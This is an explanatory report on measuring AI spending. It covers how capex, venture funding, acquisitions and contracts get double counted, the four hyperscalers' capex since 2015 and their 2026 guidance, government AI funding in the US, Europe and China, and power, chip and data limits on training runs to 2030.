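The four reported amounts add up to $2.45, although only one dollar entered the chain. In practice, the cloud company often buys the chips first and recovers the cost from customers over several years. The same money can then appear in different years' statistics, which makes the overlap harder to notice.

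Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it, because chip makers and cloud companies invest in the AI developers that buy from them. Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026) reports that Nvidia invested more than $40 billion in AI companies' shares in the first four months of 2026, and that cloud companies tie their investments to long-term cloud contracts. For example, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years, according to Dun's *Sub-$10M Seeds Fueling Agentic AI Infra for Enterprise Security, Compliance, Search*. Amazon's investment could cover at most a quarter of that spending, so Anthropic has to pay for most of it from revenue or other investors' money.

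Acquisitions also inflate the total, because the buyer pays the previous owners and the deal itself adds no computing capacity. SpaceX's merger with xAI in early 2026 was a $250 billion deal, according to PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), a report by a data company and the US venture capital association. That is 60% of the four companies' capex in 2025.

An acquisition can also overlap with capex. In April, Google's parent, Alphabet, raised its 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion. The company attributed the increase to its purchase of Intersect, a data centre business, according to om.co's *What I Learned about Hyperscalers’ AI Spend* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, lists the same deal as an acquisition for $4.75 billion plus debt.

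Analysts can avoid double counting by measuring money at only one stage. Capex is the best guide to what companies are building, while private funding shows how much investors are willing to risk on AI companies. Developers' spending on compute shows the cost of training and running their models.

### Capex since 2015

Fitzgerald builds his capex series from company filings. *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, published on his website Platformonomics, gives the totals for 2024 and 2025, which include equipment acquired through finance leases. Voronoi, a site that publishes data charts, has figures for the same four companies for earlier years.

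| Year | Capex of the four companies | Growth per year since the previous row | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $24 billion | | Voronoi |
| 2020 | $94 billion | 1.3× | Voronoi |
| 2023 | $155 billion | 1.2× | Fitzgerald |
| 2024 | $251 billion | 1.6× | Platformonomics |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 1.7× | Platformonomics |
| 2026 (company forecasts) | $720 billion to $740 billion | 1.7× to 1.8× | Fitzgerald |

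The first two figures are less reliable. Voronoi's total for 2024 is $224 billion, $27 billion less than the total from company filings, probably because it leaves out finance leases. Voronoi also describes a $315 billion projection for 2025 alone as the combined spending from 2015 to 2025. But its 2020 figure is about right. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) puts the 2026 forecasts of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft at $495 billion, six times their 2020 spending, which implies that they spent about $83 billion in 2020. Adding Meta's roughly $15 billion brings the total to about $98 billion.

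The timing of the increase suggests that AI caused most of it. Microsoft, which had early access to OpenAI's technology through a partnership, raised capex by 45% in 2023. Meta and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, cut theirs that year. Google needed more than a year after ChatGPT's release to start building faster, and its capex then rose 63% in 2024 and 74% in 2025.

This spending is now large even by the standards of the whole US economy. S&P Global (2026) calculates that the four companies and Oracle increased their share of capex in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, from 13% in 2020 to 30% in 2025.

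### The latest quarter and the 2026 forecasts

Companies give investors forecasts, called guidance, of their own spending. The table compares the four companies' guidance at the start of 2026 with their latest figures, as collected by Fitzgerald. Microsoft's rise over the year is calculated from the other figures.

| Company | Capex, 2025 | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Rise in a year | Guidance for 2026, January | Guidance for 2026, October |
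|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $134.7 billion | $78.7 billion | 118% | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $91.5 billion | $51.4 billion | 114% | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $72.2 billion | $34.9 billion | 80% | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $118 billion | $45.2 billion | About 30% | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | $416 billion | Over $210 billion | 84% | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

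The four companies had spent about $515 billion by the end of September. To meet their guidance, they need to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion in the fourth quarter, about as much as in the third or slightly more.

Guidance for the current year has so far been too low. It rose about 14% between January and July 2026. Only Microsoft cut its guidance in October, by $5 billion, because other companies were late in delivering data centre capacity. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

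Epoch AI's trend for five companies, including Oracle, implied spending of $770 billion in 2026. Company statements at the time suggested slower growth. After the upward revisions, the five would reach $770 billion if Oracle spent only $30 billion to $50 billion. For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google also expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion that year, about 1.4 times their 2026 total.

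### Why totals for the same year differ

Totals for 2025 range from $416 billion to about $500 billion. Epoch AI's total for five companies is nearly $500 billion, and GII Research gives $500 billion for hyperscale companies. Including Oracle explains only part of the gap between Epoch AI's figure and Fitzgerald's. Platformonomics estimates that Oracle's capex over its entire history is about equal to the increase in Amazon's or Microsoft's capex in 2025 alone, which was $40 billion to $50 billion.

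Much of the remaining difference probably comes from leases. Epoch AI found that Microsoft's capex figure includes new finance leases and equipment it has received but not yet paid for. Meta counts repayments on its leases instead of the value of new ones, and Alphabet and Oracle report only cash purchases. To compare the companies, Epoch AI adds cash purchases and new finance leases from standardized entries in their filings, though it has to estimate the leases for Meta and Oracle. Microsoft acquired $29 billion of equipment through finance leases in 2025, so an analyst who leaves them out would get $89 billion instead of $118 billion. According to FactSet (2026), Microsoft's guidance for 2026 is higher than analysts' estimates for the same reason.

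Companies' fiscal years also end at different times, which makes their spending harder to add up. Microsoft's ends in June and Oracle's in May, so Microsoft's figure of $45.2 billion for its fiscal first quarter covers the third quarter of the calendar year. If capex grows 1.72× a year, the rate Epoch AI measured from mid-2023 to the end of 2025, a total for the 12 months to June is about 24% lower than one for the 12 months to the following December.

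Some spending on data centres never appears in capex. Meta owns only 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total, and it will rent the buildings once they are ready. Other investors are paying for the remaining $33 billion or so, and Meta will record its rent as an operating cost. Epoch AI also leaves out operating leases, which are ordinary rentals, so its total understates the capacity available to the companies.

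Other differences are mistakes. Stanford HAI reports that Google's capex in 2025 was more than $150 billion, but the figure based on filings is $91.5 billion. Platformonomics says the most common error is to count all of Amazon's capex as cloud spending, which added almost $40 billion of spending on warehouses, trucks and other retail investment to the 2025 figure.

### How much of it is for AI

None of the companies discloses how much of its capex is for AI. *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates*, from the credit research firm CreditSights, put AI's share of the five largest companies' 2026 capex at about 75%, or $450 billion of a projected $602 billion. At the same share, $540 billion to $555 billion of the four companies' latest guidance would be for AI.

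A rough check gives a similar answer. Suppose none of the $155 billion of capex in 2023 was for AI, and that non-AI spending has stayed at that level. The remaining $565 billion to $585 billion of the 2026 guidance, or 78% to 79%, would then be for AI. Some of the 2023 spending was already for AI, which would make this estimate too low, but non-AI spending has probably grown since, which would make it too high. Amazon's AI share is the hardest to estimate, because AWS accounted for only 65% of its capex in the third quarter of 2026 and also runs ordinary websites and databases. Amazon's total also includes a satellite network.

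Higher prices account for part of the growth. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its 2026 capex to component prices, according to om.co. That is 15% of the $170 billion Microsoft now expects to spend and almost half of its increase from 2025. Meta also cited component prices as a reason for raising its guidance.

The effect could be larger for the group as a whole. TrendForce estimates that memory and flash take up 47% of large cloud companies' capex. If the companies pay twice as much per gigabyte as in 2025, price increases would account for almost a quarter of their capex. The four companies' spending is set to grow about 1.75× in 2026. If price increases make up 15% to 24% of that year's capex, the amount of equipment and buildings would grow only 1.3× to 1.5×. Computing power can still grow faster, because newer chips do more per dollar.

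### Private investment since 2013

The AI Index uses investment data from Quid, a data company. Its broadest measure, corporate investment, combines private funding, acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings. This total rose from $14.6 billion in 2013 to $33.8 billion in 2016 and $581.7 billion in 2025, an average growth of about 1.36× a year over the whole period.

| Year | Corporate investment | Of which private funding | Of which acquisitions |
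|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $53.7 billion | $25.7 billion | $24.7 billion |
| 2018 | $79.6 billion | $43.1 billion | $21.9 billion |
| 2019 | $103.3 billion | $58.2 billion | $36.4 billion |
| 2020 | $221.9 billion | $73.8 billion | $39.8 billion |
| 2021 | $360.7 billion | $145.4 billion | $175.4 billion |
| 2022 | $253.3 billion | $113.0 billion | $121.4 billion |
| 2023 | $201.0 billion | $104.3 billion | $82.3 billion |
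| 2024 | $253.0 billion | $151.5 billion | $92.2 billion |
| 2025 | $581.7 billion | $344.7 billion | $214.4 billion |

Corporate investment has grown much less steadily than capex. It fell 44% from 2021 to 2023, then almost tripled in two years. Private funding fell less, by 28%, because acquisitions had made up almost half of corporate investment at its 2021 peak.

A few very large rounds account for much of the private funding. Quid recorded 5,505 funding events in 2025, of which 28 were above $1 billion, up from 15 the year before. OpenAI's $40 billion round was 12% of the year's total. The number of newly funded AI companies rose 71%, even as the largest companies received more of the money.

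American companies received $285.9 billion in 2025, which was 83% of the total and 23 times the $12.4 billion that Chinese companies received. The gap has widened, since the cumulative American total since 2013 is less than six times the Chinese one. These figures understate Chinese investment because they leave out most of the Chinese government's funding.

### Checking the private figures

PitchBook's data provide a check on the American figures. In 2024, AI companies received about half of US venture funding, or roughly $109 billion, almost the same as the AI Index's $110 billion. For 2025, NVCA (2026) puts US venture funding at $320 billion, of which 65.4%, or $209 billion, went to AI. The AI Index's figure is much higher, at $285.9 billion. US private AI investment therefore grew either 1.9× or 2.6× in 2025, depending on the source. One possible reason for the gap is that the AI Index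 also counts private equity, which often pays for large projects such as data centres.

Trackers disagree more about what counts as an AI company than about total funding. Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) estimates that AI received just over a quarter of venture funding worldwide in 2025. US companies received about 57% of global funding late that year. If 65% of that went to AI, American AI companies alone received about 37% of the world total, so Bain must be using a narrower definition of an AI company.

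The AI Index has no annual figure for 2026 yet, so venture trackers are the best source for that year. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that AI companies received 82.7% of the $515.8 billion invested in US start-ups in the first nine months, or about $427 billion. That is already twice PitchBook's figure for all of 2025.

Estimates of worldwide venture funding are fairly consistent. Crunchbase, another data company, counted $510 billion for the first half of 2026 (Riley, *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*, 2026). For the third quarter, it counted $159 billion, of which $102 billion went to AI (International Business Times, *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding*, 2026). The accounting firm KPMG counted $170.9 billion for the same quarter, 7% more (Financial News, *AI megadeals drive venture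 capital to $170.9bn in third quarter*, 2026).

Huxiu reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received 43% of all venture funding worldwide in the first half of the year, which would be about $219 billion. OpenAI's $122 billion round in March was the largest ever. PitchBook-NVCA counted $195.6 billion for five companies in the first quarter, 73% of the US total of $267.2 billion reported in GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* (2026).

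US venture funding then fell to about $146 billion in the second quarter and $103 billion in the third, mostly because of the absence of giant rounds. Without the five largest deals of the first quarter and Anthropic's $65 billion round in the second, quarterly funding rose from $72 billion to $80 billion and then to $103 billion. In the third quarter, a record 27 companies worldwide raised $1 billion or more, but together they took only about a third of the money.

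### Money announced and money spent

Even a completed funding round can include money that isn't new. PitchBook-NVCA notes that investors had already committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round, so only $50 billion was new. Companies often receive large rounds in instalments. An analyst who counts each commitment when the investor makes it and again when the company announces the round will overstate the total.

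The gap is wider for construction plans. In January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX announced Stargate, a joint venture to build AI data centres in the United States. They planned to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029, and headlines used the higher figure. Stargate's first site, in Abilene, had a capacity of 824 megawatts in November 2026. At $30 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt, that represents $25 billion to $33 billion of construction and equipment, or 5% to 7% of $500 billion. Total spending was higher because other Stargate sites were under construction, but most of the $500 billion was still only planned.

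In September 2025, OpenAI also signed a five-year, $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle that starts in 2027. Oracle will provide 4.5 gigawatts of capacity for Stargate, so adding the contract to Stargate's $500 billion counts some of the same data centres twice. The contract is also a poor measure of what those data centres cost to build. S&P Global cites an estimate of $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, and Epoch AI's data suggest up to $40 billion. At those rates, 4.5 gigawatts would cost $113 billion to $180 billion. The rest of the $300 billion would have to cover electricity, staff, financing and Oracle's profit.

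Regional pledges are usually part of a company's overall capex. In late 2025, Google announced $40 billion for Texas through 2027, Microsoft $17.5 billion for India, and Amazon over $35 billion for India by 2030. Adding these sums to the companies' capex guidance for the same years would count the money twice. Amazon's pledge also covers logistics, so only part of it is for AI.

Signed contracts are firmer than announcements, but they are still for future spending. At the end of September 2026, Google had purchase commitments of $924 billion, about 4.6 times its expected capex for the year. It also had $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not started. The purchase commitments include inventory and energy as well as equipment, so not all of them will become capex.

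Commitments by different companies can overlap too. Anthropic has $895.4 billion of compute commitments, and Google is one of its suppliers. When Anthropic agrees to rent chips from Google, Google may order those chips from its own suppliers. Adding the two companies' commitments would then count the chips twice.

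## Adding up what states invest

The US government budgeted about $4.2 billion for AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, about 1% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on capital expenditure in 2025. Bank of America expected the Chinese government to provide more than half of China's AI capital expenditure in 2025. Neither figure covers all government support for AI, because governments also buy AI systems, subsidise chip factories and own shares in AI companies.

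### Forms of public money

| Form | What governments usually publish | What analysts have to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Awards and agency budgets | How much of a broader project is AI |
| Procurement | Contracts, sometimes only their maximum value | Actual payments and classified work |
| Public computing centres | Construction budgets | How much of their use is for AI |
| Chip subsidies and tax credits | Grants to chip makers | The cost of the credits, and the share of chips for AI |
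| State-backed venture funds | Money raised | Money invested in AI, and how much of it is public |
| Sovereign wealth funds | Large deals | The fund's share of each deal |

Adding up these forms of investment can count the same money twice. The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025) describes a fund that is a joint venture between a state-backed investment manager and the "Big Fund", China's main state fund for the chip industry. Any money that the Big Fund puts into the new fund appears in both funds' totals.

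### American research and procurement

NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, collects AI figures from each agency. The figures for 2024 onwards come from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), and the 2023 figures from an earlier NITRD table.

| Fiscal year | Mainly AI research | AI part of other research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
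| 2023 (actual) | $1.9 billion | $1.2 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 2024 (actual) | $2.2 billion | $1.7 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 2025 (estimate) | $2.4 billion | $1.8 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 2026 (request) | $1.8 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.8 billion |

The amounts in the second column depend on judgement. The National Institutes of Health supplied $980 million of the $1.7 billion in 2024, mostly for research on large datasets, and someone had to decide how much of that research was AI.

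The White House requested a third less for AI in 2026 than the estimate for 2025, but this comparison probably exaggerates the cut. Agencies often spend more than the request in priority areas, according to NITRD, and the 2025 estimate was 26% above the $3.3 billion request. The 2026 request is 15% below the 2025 request. Even that figure is rough, because NITRD described its older figures as nondefence spending, while the new ones include the military. The 2026 request for AI is about 1.6% of the $181.4 billion that the Congressional Research Service calculates for all federal research.

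Stanford HAI instead adds up individual awards, which gives a longer series. It counts $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, made up of $15.9 billion in grants, $3.9 billion in contracts and about $0.65 billion in Other Transaction Agreements, a more flexible kind of contract. Annual spending rose from about $80 million in 2013 to $5.9 billion in 2024, or 1.5× a year. Growth slowed from a doubling in 2021 to 20% in 2024.

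Stanford HAI's 2024 figure is about 50% larger than NITRD's. It includes procurement, but grants alone come to $5.05 billion. One likely reason for the gap is that Stanford HAI counts all later spending on an award once AI appears in it, while agencies report only the AI part of broader research to NITRD. The two totals cover much of the same work, so adding them would count that work twice.

The Defense Department accounted for 74% of the $810 million in contracts and similar agreements in 2024. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) find that AI contract spending is rising sharply and still goes mainly to defence. They describe the government as in an experimental phase, which fits the small size of most awards in Stanford HAI's data, where the median contract was worth about $150,000.

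### Britain, France and Germany

European governments awarded about $3.7 billion in AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Britain accounted for $1.6 billion, Germany for $505 million and France for $320 million. Britain awarded $454 million in 2024, 28% of its total for the period.

The European figure of $3.7 billion leaves out grants, so comparing it with the American $20.4 billion would be misleading. American contracts and Other Transaction Agreements came to about $4.6 billion over the same years, so the gap in procurement is much smaller. That gap may be wider than these figures suggest, because many European contracts list only a maximum value, and governments may spend less than that.

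Public computing centres are a larger part of Europe's effort. The EU and European countries buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which reports a budget of about €4.1 billion from three EU programmes. National governments match the EU's contributions. This money pays for ordinary scientific computing and quantum computers as well as AI.

Stanford HAI counts 44 state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from three in 2018. North America had 41 and China 85. These counts include partnerships with companies and don't show how large the machines are. Companies owned more than 80% of the computing power in the systems that Pilz and colleagues studied.

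### Chip subsidies and sovereign funds

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provides much more money than the federal AI research budget. It allocated $52.7 billion to chip manufacturing and research, according to Atlas Current's *Which Countries Are Investing Most Aggressively in AI Right Now* (2026), or about $10.5 billion a year if spread over five years. Only part of that supports AI, because the law also pays for factories that make chips for cars, phones and weapons.

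The law also created a tax credit for chip factories, which Congress raised in 2025 from 25% to 35% of the investment. A company that spends $20 billion on a qualifying factory can therefore reduce its taxes by $7 billion. The credit has no overall limit, so its cost depends on how much companies build.

Sovereign wealth funds invest a state's savings, often abroad. Their investments in AI companies usually appear in statistics as private funding. For example, Qatar's fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025, but Anthropic didn't publish how much each investor paid. It is therefore easier to list the deals Gulf funds have joined than to add up what they spent.

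Stargate shows how hard it can be to tell public from private money. President Trump announced the project, but CIO Africa's *EU Unveils €200 Billion InvestAI Initiative Amid Intensifying Global AI Race* reports that the money was to come from its corporate investors. Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, Mubadala, is a founding partner of one of these investors, MGX, so some of Stargate's funding may be public money from Abu Dhabi.

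### China's funds and the range of estimates

China invests much of its public money through government guidance funds, which direct state capital to industries the government wants to develop. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts their committed capital at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) over two decades, across all industries. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that the funds put $184 billion into AI firms from 2000 to 2023. The chip industry has its own fund, the Big Fund, whose third phase began in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion).

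The $184 billion averages $7.7 billion a year. For 2018, the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a research centre that advises the White House, estimated that guidance funds invested at most $6 billion in AI. Investment was probably higher in 2018 than in the early 2000s, so the two figures are hard to reconcile. They may be based on different definitions of an AI firm. Counting every yuan invested in a firm that does some AI work gives a much higher total than counting only the part that funds that work.

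Estimates of China's AI spending differ widely even for public research programmes that award money through open competition, which are among the country's most transparent. The institute put AI spending at $138 million across three of these programmes, while Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated $211 million to $452 million. For one programme, the institute classed 0.7% of spending as AI, and CSET classed 3% to 13%. The institute concluded that nobody could credibly estimate the government's total nondefence spending on AI research.

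Any estimate of China's state spending on AI depends heavily on the share of the science and technology budget assumed to go to AI. China set aside 1.24 trillion yuan (about $174 billion) for science and technology in 2025, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. If 0.7% of that went to AI, AI spending would be $1.2 billion, while a 13% share would be $23 billion.

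Estimates of capex are much higher because they include data centres. Bank of America forecast $84 billion to $98 billion of Chinese AI capex in 2025, including $56 billion from the government and $24 billion from internet companies (Tech Wire Asia, 2025). But researchers cited by China Banking News expected the large technology companies and three telecoms operators to invest 490 billion yuan, or about $69 billion. The state controls all three operators, so analysts may disagree about whether their spending is corporate or public.

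Announced plans can also make public spending look larger than it is. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that China was preparing a five-year, 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) plan for data centres. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traces the number to January 2025, when officials gave it as a projection of total investment, not as a government budget.

### From InvestAI's €200 billion to money paid out

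In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI, according to the Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). She said that companies and investors had pledged €150 billion and that InvestAI would add €50 billion. The total included €20 billion for AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training and running AI models.

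The €50 billion wasn't all new public money. Techzine's *EU launches InvestAI* reports that the funding would come from existing EU programmes. The OECD describes a layered fund that uses EU grants and equity to reduce the risk for other investors, whose money also counts toward the amount mobilised.

In July 2026, the EU invited bids for up to seven gigafactory sites. The expected investment is more than €30 billion ($34 billion), of which €10 billion would be public (DW, 2026). About half of the public money would come from the EU and half from member states, but the EU could commit only €1 billion under its current budget (european.cloud, 2026). The rest of the EU's share depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which governments were still negotiating.

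| Stage | Amount | Share of €200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| InvestAI's headline | €200 billion | 100% |
| Without the private pledges | €50 billion | 25% |
| Public money planned for gigafactories | €10 billion | 5% |
| EU part of this | €5 billion | 2.5% |
| EU money available under the current budget | €1 billion | 0.5% |
| Paid to gigafactories by early December 2026 | None | 0% |

Member states should match the €1 billion, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). That would bring the firmer public money to about €2 billion. The last row is zero because the EU hasn't chosen any gigafactories yet, but other parts of InvestAI may already have paid out money through existing programmes.

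The planned amounts are consistent with one another. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports an EU funding limit of €500 million for each of four projects and €1 billion for each of three larger ones, for a total of up to €5 billion. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, quotes a Commission proposal that the EU cover up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment. On €30 billion, that would be up to €5.1 billion.

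But the budget may be too small for the planned number of chips. Open Future gives a minimum of 75,000 AI chips at each of four sites and 100,000 at each of three, or at least 600,000 in total. That is only slightly more than the 550,000 Elon Musk says are at Colossus 2 alone. Epoch AI estimates the cost of Colossus 2 at about $81,000 per Blackwell chip, including buildings and equipment. At that rate, 600,000 chips would cost $49 billion, compared with a budget of $34 billion. Cheaper chips could close part of the gap.

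The public money will mostly pay for computing time. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes governments as an "anchor customer", whose guaranteed purchases make it easier for a consortium to raise private money. The consortium will record the full construction cost as capex and the governments' payments as revenue, so adding the €10 billion to that capex would count the money twice.

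Governments will probably make most of these payments in 2028 or later, because the EU plans to choose the projects in early 2027 and expects them to start operating within 18 months. In October 2026, the EU moved the bidding deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since the original deadline was still three weeks away. Nokia and four other companies were preparing a bid in November, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026).

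Public support may cover well below a third of a single site's cost. Portugal has offered up to €200 million for computing time at a proposed site in Sines, and EuroHPC would match it, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) cites a Commission estimate of at least €4 billion to €5 billion per gigafactory, so the combined €400 million would cover at most 8% to 10% of the cost.

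### States and companies on the same basis

Stanford HAI compares $20.4 billion of American public spending over the 12 years from 2013 to 2024 with $285.9 billion of private investment in the single year 2025. In 2024, public spending was $5.9 billion and private investment was about $110 billion, 19 times as much. Even the 2024 figures compare government spending with money that companies raised and may not have spent yet.

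The table instead compares similar kinds of spending.

| Kind of spending | State | Companies | State spending as a share of company spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| US research, 2025 | $4.2 billion (federal AI research) | $9 billion (OpenAI's research compute, projected) | 47% |
| US computing infrastructure | $1.2 billion (proposed in 2026 for AI supercomputers) | $540–555 billion (AI part of four companies' 2026 capex) | 0.2% |
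| EU gigafactories, planned | €10 billion | €20 billion | 50% |
| Chinese AI capex, 2025 forecast | $56 billion | $24 billion (internet companies only) | 233% |

Buntz (2026) reports the supercomputer proposal in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*. At $30 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt, $1.2 billion would pay for a site of 30 to 40 megawatts, about 4% of the power of Colossus 2.

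The state plays a much larger role in China, but that doesn't make up for lower company spending. Even the high forecast of $98 billion for all Chinese AI capex in 2025 is about a fifth of what Bain expected the United States to spend each year, according to The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*.

### Support that budgets leave out

Tax exemptions may be the largest omission. Many American states charge no sales tax on data centre equipment. CreditSights estimated that AI would make up 75% of the largest companies' capex in 2026. If the share was the same for the four companies in 2025, they spent about $310 billion on AI. A 6% sales tax on all of it would have raised $19 billion, more than four times the federal AI research budget. The real saving is smaller because some of the money was spent on buildings, or on equipment in other countries.

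Military spending on AI is harder to estimate. Public contract data leave out classified work, and the cost of AI inside a weapon may appear only as part of the weapon's price. In April 2026, the White House proposed $1.5 trillion for defence. If 1% of that went to AI, AI spending would be $15 billion, but the true share isn't public.

A state loan guarantee can help a company even if the government never pays anything. If a guarantee lowered the interest rate on €20 billion of loans by two percentage points, borrowers would save €400 million a year. The government's budget might show no cost unless a borrower failed to repay.

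Cheap electricity probably matters less. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so a discount of 2 cents per kilowatt-hour saves about $175 million a year. Over six years, that is about $1 billion, or 3% of the cost of building the site.

A deliberately generous total for the United States would include $5.9 billion of grants and contracts in 2024, $10.5 billion a year from the CHIPS Act, $15 billion of military spending and $19 billion of sales tax. The sum is about $50 billion, or 16% of the four companies' estimated AI capex in 2025. Government's contribution is therefore much larger than its research budgets, but companies still pay for most of the construction.

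Annual totals also leave out the value of earlier public research, such as the work on AlexNet at a public university. The grants for such work were tiny by today's standards, and comparing spending within a single year cannot show how much later corporate investment depended on them.

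## Judging whether power, chips and data can keep up

A training run 200 times as large as GPT-6 Astra's will probably be physically possible by 2030, but it would need about seven times the electricity that the city of San Diego uses. Since 2024, the tightest shortage in AI chip production has moved from packaging to memory, and long waits for grid connections have delayed many American data centres. The largest known run used about 1% of the AI computing power that chip makers had sold, so these shortages and delays don't explain its size.

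### The 2024 feasibility study

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated how large a training run could be by 2030 if companies were willing to pay for it. If training compute kept growing 4× a year, the largest run would reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI calculated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow, assuming that a run lasts two to nine months and that one developer can get 10% to 40% of the available chips and power.

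| Constraint | Estimate for 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 290 to 440 microseconds per layer | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

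The power calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 H100s needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24 = 5.6 gigawatts

To estimate the power supply, Epoch AI assumed that the capacity of American data centres would grow 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts to 90. Other uses would take about 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have 8 gigawatts.

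The same run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents working for 146 days at 8-bit speed and 40% utilization. If one developer can get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. Epoch AI expected chip production to grow 30% to 100% a year. In its median projection, a single developer could get enough chips for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The data limit comes from the scaling laws of Hoffmann and colleagues, under which a developer gets the most from its compute by using about 20 training tokens per parameter. Combining that ratio with the rule that compute is 6 × parameters × tokens gives

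training compute ≈ 0.3 × tokens²

so twice as much data supports a run four times as large. Epoch AI put the text on the indexed web at about 500 trillion tokens, enough for 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video might add another 400 trillion, though that depends on how many tokens an image is worth, for which Epoch AI considered anything from 2 to 290.

Latency is the delay in moving signals through a training run. A model's layers work one after another, and each batch of training examples has to finish before the next begins, because the parameters change in between. Extra chips can't shorten this sequence. Epoch AI assumed that each batch of 60 million tokens takes at least 120 microseconds per layer. A model with 700 trillion parameters would need 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 233 million batches. Finishing in nine months would leave a tenth of a second for each batch, enough for about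 850 layers. Epoch AI calculated that no larger model could finish training in that time, which caps a run at 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Slower signals between servers reduce the cap to about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible, with power the first limit reached and chips the second. It thought power would be easier to expand, because many companies can build power plants and very few can make advanced chips.

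### Grid connections and gas turbines

AI data centres have grown faster than the study assumed. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts their worldwide power capacity at about 30 gigawatts in late 2025, as much as the study expected for the United States alone in 2030. Forecasts have also risen. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* reports that Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute expect American AI capacity to exceed 50 gigawatts by 2030. Anthropic expects the country to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028.

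The starting points of these forecasts are uncertain. The same article puts American AI capacity at about 5 gigawatts in 2025. If the United States had 72% of the 30 gigawatts, matching its share of computing power, it had about 22 gigawatts by the end of that year. A few months of growth can't explain that gap, so the two estimates probably count different things.

Individual sites are also growing quickly. New Carlisle has already passed 1 gigawatt, the low end of the study's range for 2030. Epoch AI expects the largest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, to reach 2.3 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would be about 3.6 gigawatts by then, so known plans fall short of the trend.

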